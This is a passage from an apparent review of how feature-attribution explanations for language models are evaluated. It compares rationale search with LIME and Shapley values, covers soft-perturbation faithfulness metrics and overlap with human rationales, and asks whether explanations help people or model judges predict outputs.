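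### A contest with 1,000 runs per explanation

Hase and colleagues then compared explanation methods under a limit on model runs, counting both forward and backward passes. Most methods could use 1,000 runs. For each text, each method chose 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The comparison included LIME, two gradient-based methods and several kinds of search.

Random search draws sets of the required size at random and returns the one with the best score. Parallel Local Search begins with ten random sets. In each set, it swaps kept words for hidden ones and accepts a swap only if the score improves. It never tests the same set twice, and each of the ten searches gets 100 runs.

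The table shows results for BERT models trained on masked texts, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random search | Sufficiency: Parallel Local Search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random search | Comprehensiveness: Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
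| Evidence Inference | −14.9 | −12.7 | −20.3 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 0.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | −5.9 | −6.0 | −9.8 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |

LIME was the best of the methods that score words, but random search beat it on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. The comparisons covered these five datasets, with and without training on masked texts. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in seven of the ten. Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. It had the best sufficiency in all ten comparisons and the best comprehensiveness in nine.

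Random search does well partly because short texts have few possible explanations. An SNLI text has about 24 words, so keeping 5% of them means choosing two, and there are only 276 pairs. A thousand random draws will find nearly all of them. The texts in Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical articles, average about 480 words, and there are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to choose 5% of those. Parallel Local Search beat random search on comprehensiveness by 12.2 points on Evidence Inference and by 1.6 points on SNLI.

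A sixth dataset contained film-review sentences short enough for Hase and colleagues to check every possible set of words. Parallel Local Search matched the best possible sufficiency of 2.68, random search reached 2.70, and LIME reached 5.92 (lower is better).

The comparison favoured the search methods in two ways. The search methods could optimise sufficiency for the sufficiency test and comprehensiveness for the comprehensiveness test, and could return different words for each, while LIME had to use one set of scores for both. The search methods also had 1,000 runs for each of the four explanation lengths, whereas one set of LIME scores covers every length.

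When Hase and colleagues gave the searches 250 runs per length to make the total number of runs equal, a search method did best in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME did best in 8, seven of them on comprehensiveness. The better choice therefore depends on how many lengths a user wants and which measure matters more.

A more basic objection to searching for sufficient words is that the search can leave out words the model used. Suppose a model decides whether a list contains more 8s than 1s by counting both. A single 8 is enough to produce the answer "more 8s", so a search may return one 8 as the explanation, even though the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that this is a correct solution to the search problem, and that anyone who dislikes it should change the objective. That is a good defence of searching, but it means that an explanation with a better sufficiency score doesn't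 necessarily include more of the words the model used.

These experiments used only BERT-type classifiers and included no Shapley method. They show that a good search beats LIME at optimising these measures, but not how it would compare with Shapley values on a model that generates text.

### Soft perturbation

Ordinary masking tests use only the ranking of the words, not the sizes of their scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed a softer test that uses the scores themselves. It randomly sets parts of each word's numerical representation to zero, with probabilities that depend on the word's score, instead of removing whole words. The two measures are Soft-NS (normalised sufficiency) and Soft-NC (normalised comprehensiveness).

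Zhao and Aletras compared these measures with the ordinary ones by checking how often each rated a real attribution method above random scores. Soft-NC did so 52.9% of the time and ordinary normalised comprehensiveness 39.4%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% for the soft version and 34.9% for the ordinary one. Ties count against a measure, which may explain some of the low figures, but the best result is only slightly above one half.

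Huang and Chan studied a later version for language models, which keeps or zeroes out each word's whole representation at random. In the sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept. In the comprehensiveness test, it has an 80% chance of being removed. If *D* is the distance between the model's original next-token probabilities and those after the perturbation, the measures are

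Soft-NS = max(0, *D*(all words zeroed) − *D*(high-scoring words mostly kept)) / *D*(all words zeroed)

Soft-NC = *D*(high-scoring words mostly removed) / *D*(all words zeroed)

Higher is better for both. A Soft-NC above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them.

This version favours methods with larger average scores, because larger scores keep more words in the sufficiency test and remove more in the comprehensiveness test. In the running example, if we use the Shapley values 0.187, 0.397 and 0.017 as the chances of keeping each word, the model receives 0.6 words on average and gives "bark" an average probability of 0.16. Doubling every score keeps 1.2 words on average and raises the probability to 0.34, without changing the words' relative importance.

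The bias was large in practice. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132. Among the real methods, only Huang and Chan's scored higher, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

### Fixing the expected share of words

Huang and Chan correct this by choosing a target share of words, π, and raising all of a method's scores to a power α so that their average equals π. They solve for α separately for each method and text, repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, and measure the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

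In the running example, a target of 1.2 words requires an α of about 0.5 for the original Shapley values. This changes them to about 0.44, 0.63 and 0.13, and the average probability of "bark" becomes 0.30. The doubled scores need no adjustment and still give 0.34. The correction therefore equalises the expected number of words but doesn't completely remove the effect of the scores' scale.

Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways of running the test. Under dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text, as it normally would, so hiding one word can change how much it draws from the others. Under fixed routing, the model stays closer to the original computation by reusing the attention weights from the original text, so a change in the output mainly reflects the loss of the hidden words' content.

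They tested nine sets of scores on three classification datasets and two datasets of generated text. The table shows some of the averages under dynamic routing. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with attention:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: π-Soft-NS | Llama 3.1 8B: π-Soft-NC | Mistral 7B: π-Soft-NS | Mistral 7B: π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
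| DeepLIFT (gradient-based) | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Zeroing one token at a time | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

No method dominated on sufficiency, where most of the real methods had similar scores and their order changed between the two models. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama comes from BoolQ, where it scored 2.398. Without BoolQ, its average is 0.550, behind last-layer attention at 0.567 and zeroing one token at a time at 0.568. Under fixed routing on Llama, Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine.

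Huang and Chan also chose the number of model layers Grad-ELLM uses by checking which number scored best on these same measures. This gave Grad-ELLM some of the advantage that a search has when it optimizes the measure it is tested on.

In Huang and Chan's plots, which cover film-review sentences, most methods clearly beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the model needs that much context or the methods rank the top words badly. Either way, the test is poor at telling methods apart at the short lengths that make rationales useful. Huang and Chan did not test a Shapley method or a search for rationales.

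Generated text is also difficult to test this way because, as Rezaee and colleagues note, a language model can sometimes write a plausible sentence from memory without the relevant part of the prompt. The output may then barely change, even if the model used the removed text when it was available.

### What sufficiency says about a rationale

A good sufficiency score does not prove that a rationale is informative. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested how the two are related, using words that people had marked as reasons for a label. They trained four small models, including BERT and GPT-Neo, on six datasets. If good sufficiency meant that the marked words were informative, they expected models to learn to identify those words more easily and to benefit more from training that directed attention to them.

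The results matched neither expectation. Sufficiency had no clear relationship with how well models learned to identify the marked words. Models also tended to be more accurate on texts where sufficiency was poor. On the task where attention training helped BERT most, the accuracy of the attention-trained model was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the largest drops than on the tenth with the smallest.

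Part of this pattern follows from the metric Kamp and colleagues use, which is the drop in the probability of the correct label. That drop can be large only if the model initially gave the label a high probability, in which case the model probably classified the text correctly.

Even without this pattern, a sufficiency score measures what the rest of the text adds to the rationale, so Kamp and colleagues suggest calling it "contextual impact". Suppose "dogs" alone gives "bark" a probability of 0.30 in two models, and the full prefix gives 0.62 in one and 0.35 in the other. The sufficiency of {dogs} is 0.32 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although "dogs" supports the prediction equally well in both. The second model's lower score is better only because the other words add less. Sufficiency can still be used to compare rationales of the same length for the same output, because they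 all share the same full-text probability.

### Conditions for a fair contest

A fair comparison between Shapley scores and rationales would use a model trained to handle missing words, and would mask words the same way when finding and testing both kinds of explanation. If the Shapley software deleted words while the rationale search and the test hid them from attention, the search would have an advantage unrelated to the quality of its explanations.

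Both explanations also need to contain the same number of words. The simplest way is to find the rationale with the search first, then take the same number of words from the top of the Shapley ranking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases, adjusting how many of each it tests so that each type covers the same number of tokens.

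Soft perturbation does not solve this problem. A rationale gives every word a score of 1 or 0, and raising these scores to a power leaves them unchanged, so the rationale can be tested only at its own length. Even at that length, it has an advantage over Shapley values. In the running example, the rationale {loud, dogs} always keeps both words and gives "bark" a probability of 0.60. If we adjust the Shapley values to keep two words on average, the choice of words varies and the average probability is only 0.45, even though "loud" and "dogs" also have the highest Shapley values.

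The number of model runs matters because Shapley estimates get worse as the text gets longer. With a limit of 1,000 runs, permutation sampling can average over 52 random orders of a 20-word prompt but only 5 orders of a 200-word prompt. A greedy search for three words would stay within the limit for either prompt. The limit should cover everything a user needs, such as explanations at several lengths or for every token of a response.

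Finally, the contest needs a measure that neither side optimised. One option is to plant the answer. Zhou and Shah gave training texts random labels, then changed the texts so that certain words revealed the label. A model trained on these texts can be accurate only by using those words, so a good explanation should rank them at the top. The table shows what share of the revealing words each method placed there:

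| What reveals the label | SHAP | LIME | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| An added word | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An added sentence | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| An added sentence, for one label only | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Changes to common words and punctuation | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| The same changes, for one label only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Beam search no longer always beats SHAP. It does better when an added sentence reveals the label, but worse when the clues are small changes such as "a" instead of "the". Beam search does best when sentences are added for one label only. Zhou and Shah attribute this to the fact that removing such a sentence turns the text into an example of the other class. The search has a similar goal, since it looks for words whose removal changes the prediction.

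These results come from classifiers, and the beam search ranked all the words instead of stopping at a small sufficient set. To run a similar test on a language model, researchers could fine-tune it on prompts in which planted words determine the next token, masking random words during training. They could then compare how well Shapley values and a rationale search identify the planted words, using the same number of model runs for each.

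## Comparing explanations with human judgement

Plausibility studies compare an explanation with people's judgement, rather than with the model's behaviour as masking tests do. Researchers usually ask people to mark the words that justify an answer, then check whether the explanation contains the same words.

### Scoring the overlap

The usual protocol comes from the ERASER benchmark, whose seven datasets cover tasks such as judging film reviews, checking claims and reading reports of medical trials. DeYoung and colleagues put the human rationales into a common format. They didn't require an exact match, because one extra word would spoil it without changing the meaning. Instead they measured the overlap between two spans by intersection-over-union (IOU):

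IOU = (words in both spans) / (words in either span)

A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with a human-marked span is above 0.5, and the matches give one F1 score. Individual words give another. Precision is the share of selected words that people marked, recall is the share of marked words that the explanation selected, and

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose people mark "loud dogs" as the reason for "bark":

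| Explanation | IOU | Match? | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| loud dogs | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| loud dogs often | 0.67 | yes | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| dogs | 0.50 | no | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The last column shows Cohen's kappa, which some studies prefer because it corrects for chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Selecting the whole prefix gives only chance agreement, so its kappa is 0, even though its token F1 is higher than that of "dogs".

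People either mark a word or leave it unmarked, so their rationales can be compared directly with extracted ones. Attribution scores must first be turned into a set of words by choosing a cut-off, which affects the result. With the Shapley values for "Loud dogs often", keeping the one, two or three highest-scoring words gives a token F1 of 0.67, 1 or 0.80. DeYoung and colleagues avoid choosing a cut-off by trying them all and measuring the area under the precision-recall curve. But this measure, like most masking tests, uses only the ranking of the words, so Shapley values and SyntaxShap both get a perfect 1 despite their different scores. Human marks also have no equivalent of a negative score.

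Annotators don't fully agree with each other. In ERASER, the average kappa between individual annotators and the majority ranged from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions to 0.85 for claim checking. A method's score also depends on the instructions annotators were given. In e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human rationales, if the relation between a pair of sentences was neutral, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. A method that selected a word from the first sentence would lose points even if the model had relied on that word.

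In ERASER's results, attention weights matched human rationales more closely than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME scored better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, for example, attention had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417, while LIME had 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random scores. LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention.

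Rationales are harder to annotate for generated text than for a single label. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) points out that several next words may be equally good, and that both meaning and grammar may favour a word. An annotator explaining "bark" might mark "loud dogs" because of the meaning, or only "dogs" because "bark" is plural. Each generated word may also need its own rationale. Studies such as the one with annotated Lambada passages avoid this problem by choosing one output word in advance.

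Sarti and colleagues' method, PECORE, compares the model's predictions with and without the preceding sentences, and explains only the output words that depend on those sentences. For instance, a model translating "Are they at the hotel?" into French has to choose between "ils" and "elles". People can mark the earlier word that shows who "they" are, and the explanation can then be checked against that word.

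### Asking a language model to name the words

A user can also simply ask a language model which words of the input support its answer. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared such answers with human rationales on three tasks. Four open models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B) classified film reviews, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about climate change. The comparison used only texts that the model had classified correctly. The kappa values cover the range across models:

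| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews in English | about 20 | about 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 (all news articles) | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

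Agreement was higher where the text contained obvious keywords, such as "hours" for overtime. The low figures for climate claims partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since the three human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.36.

For the first two tasks, Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness. They masked words step by step and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They included two gradient-based methods, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output score back through the network's layers. Masking the words that the models had named produced the steepest fall, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens. Masking human-marked words produced a fall nearly as steep. The fall was less steep with LRP, and least steep with gradient × input.

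This comparison favours the words that the models named and those that people marked. These sets of words had no order, so Brandl and Eberle used a greedy search to put the most influential words first, but kept the gradient-based methods' own rankings. When they masked the named words in random order, the effect was much weaker. The results therefore show that the models' selections include some influential words, but not that asking a model is better than computing attributions.

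The gradient-based methods also assigned much of the credit to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the input. A model may need these tokens for its internal processing, but a person would not mark them as evidence. In the news articles, the most influential tokens in human rationales included words about people's experiences, such as "victims" and "poverty". The models tended to select facts and quantities, while the gradient-based methods tended to select names and source labels such as "Reuters".

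### Do faithfulness and plausibility conflict?

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) tested six attribution methods on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for film-review sentiment, the intent of spoken commands, and news topics. In place of human experts, they used GPT-4, which received each text and its label and ranked the words by importance. On samples of 74 to 86 texts, its rankings correlated with those of one human researcher at 0.71 to 0.86.

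The faithfulness results for news topics were:

| Source of scores | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: sufficiency | RoBERTa: comprehensiveness | RoBERTa: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.887 | −0.057 | 0.839 | −0.087 |
| LIME | 0.688 | 0.136 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 | 0.307 | 0.575 | 0.337 |
| Attention weights | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.202 | 0.628 |
| Input × gradient | 0.268 | 0.560 | 0.232 | 0.516 |
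| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.613 | 0.224 | 0.522 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.682 | 0.122 | 0.645 |

Shapley values did best on both measures. GPT-4 had no access to the classifiers, yet its choices beat all four methods based on attention or gradients. These classifiers probably relied on many of the same topic words a reader would pick.

On the other two tasks, over 60% of the top four words from Shapley values and LIME were also in GPT-4's top four. Lu and Ma conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can be complementary. But the texts averaged seven to nine words, and two random sets of four words from an eight-word text would share half their words on average. The full Shapley and LIME rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's.

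Even if agreement with human judgement correlated strongly with faithfulness to the model, the two could still conflict in the cases that matter most, where a model relies on something people would not. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a medical classifier that uses patient information in the image background to separate sick from healthy patients. An explanation that highlights the background would overlap poorly with the tumour, but it would correctly show what is wrong with the classifier.

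### When explainers disagree

Attribution methods often disagree with each other as well as with people. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) looked for linguistic patterns in these disagreements. They applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP's Partition explainer, to a DistilBERT classifier trained on e-SNLI, and compared each method's four highest-scoring tokens.

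The methods tended to select different kinds of words. For three of the gradient-based methods, roughly 10% of selections were punctuation. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", one gradient-based method almost always selected the noun, while another selected "the" in about half of those cases. Both methods had selected part of the same phrase, but a word-by-word comparison would count this as a disagreement.

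Kamp and colleagues therefore used a parser to divide each text into short phrases, and counted a phrase as selected if a method selected any of its words. To measure agreement between two methods, they scored each word or phrase 1 if both methods selected it and 0.5 if only one did, ignored those that neither selected, and averaged the scores. The result ranges from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical selections. If one method selects only "loud" and the other only "dogs" in the phrase "loud dogs", their agreement is 0.5 on words but 1 on phrases.

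They also let the number of selected words vary from text to text. Under this dynamic rule, a word counts as important if its score is higher than those of its immediate neighbours and above the average for the text. With the Shapley values for "Loud dogs often", the average is 0.20 and only "dogs" qualifies. The rule drops "loud" because "dogs" scores higher, but a comparison of phrases would still credit "loud dogs".

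With the dynamic rule, average agreement was 0.61 on words and 0.69 on phrases. Random selections gave 0.54 and 0.57, so the improvement over chance was larger for phrases. But those random selections were the size of a fixed four-word explanation, and the dynamic rule often selects more. For two gradient-based methods, the dynamic rule raised the number of selected phrases from under four to between six and seven, which makes overlap more likely. Pairs that included either of these methods gained up to 0.07 in phrase agreement over the fixed rule, while the other pairs hardly changed.

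Kamp and colleagues then ran a stricter check by shuffling each method's own scores. This raised the chance level to between 0.64 and 0.69 for phrases, and the same two methods did not consistently beat it. When they instead compared each score with the average of the positive scores, the selections shrank to three to five words, and every method beat its shuffled version. The evidence for the dynamic rule therefore comes mainly from this revised threshold.

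Kamp and colleagues suggest that agreement between methods may be a rough sign of faithfulness, because independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. But they caution that some methods are similar by design. Partition and LIME agreed most, at 0.82 on phrases, but both remove words and so could share errors caused by unnatural inputs.

### Should an explanation match what people expect?

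Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue that explanations must be intelligible as well as faithful, because an accurate explanation is of little use if nobody can follow it. They also argue that an explanation has to be plausible to be intelligible. For example, if a model considered a student disengaged because the student did well on a problem, that explanation would make no sense to a teacher. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also lists plausibility as a desirable property because it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

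Others argue that rewarding plausibility can reward a false account of the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that people's knowledge of a task is independent of how the model performs it, so a true explanation can score poorly on a test based on that knowledge. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as an aim of the person or system giving the explanation, not a property of the explanation, and calls pursuing it an ethical issue.

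Pinto and Paquette accept that a faithful explanation can be implausible, and take this as evidence of a problem with the model. That weakens their case for requiring plausibility, since finding such problems is a major reason to explain a model. A doctor can understand that a classifier used the background of an image and still find this absurd. Their stronger argument is that readers have to understand what the explanation means.

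Neither MExGen's user study nor SyntaxShap's negation test shows that plausibility is necessary or that it is harmful. To show that it is necessary, researchers would need evidence that people understand or use faithful explanations better when the explanations match their expectations. Showing harm would require models whose reasoning is already known, and cases in which a false explanation gets a higher plausibility score than the true one.

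An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they predict the output after the input is changed, or choose a change that would alter it. Pinto and Paquette recommend both because people can succeed only if the explanation is accurate and they understand it. For example, random highlights would not help anyone find a change that would reverse a prediction.

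### Predicting answers to new questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a test of this kind with attributions from MExGen. Three open models answered questions about short passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions:

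| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Highest-scoring sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A single word barely helped the judge, while a sentence helped considerably. Both together helped less than the sentence alone, so the judge may have been responding partly to the format.

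Some of the gains may also come from explanations helping to answer the question rather than giving insight into the model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's step-by-step reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself. They ran this check only on the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the highlighted sentences' benefit was specific to each model.

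The judge was also a language model, and people may benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the same two researchers asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. The explanations were prose written by GPT-4, not highlighted words. Seeing them raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one, persuaded by a detail irrelevant to the new question.

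Language-model judges gained far more from such explanations in the same study. The stronger judge gained about 15 percentage points and the weaker one about 31, averaged over several models and types of question. On the questions that people also answered, a judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The benefit of highlighted sentences for GPT-5-mini is therefore weak evidence that they would help human readers.
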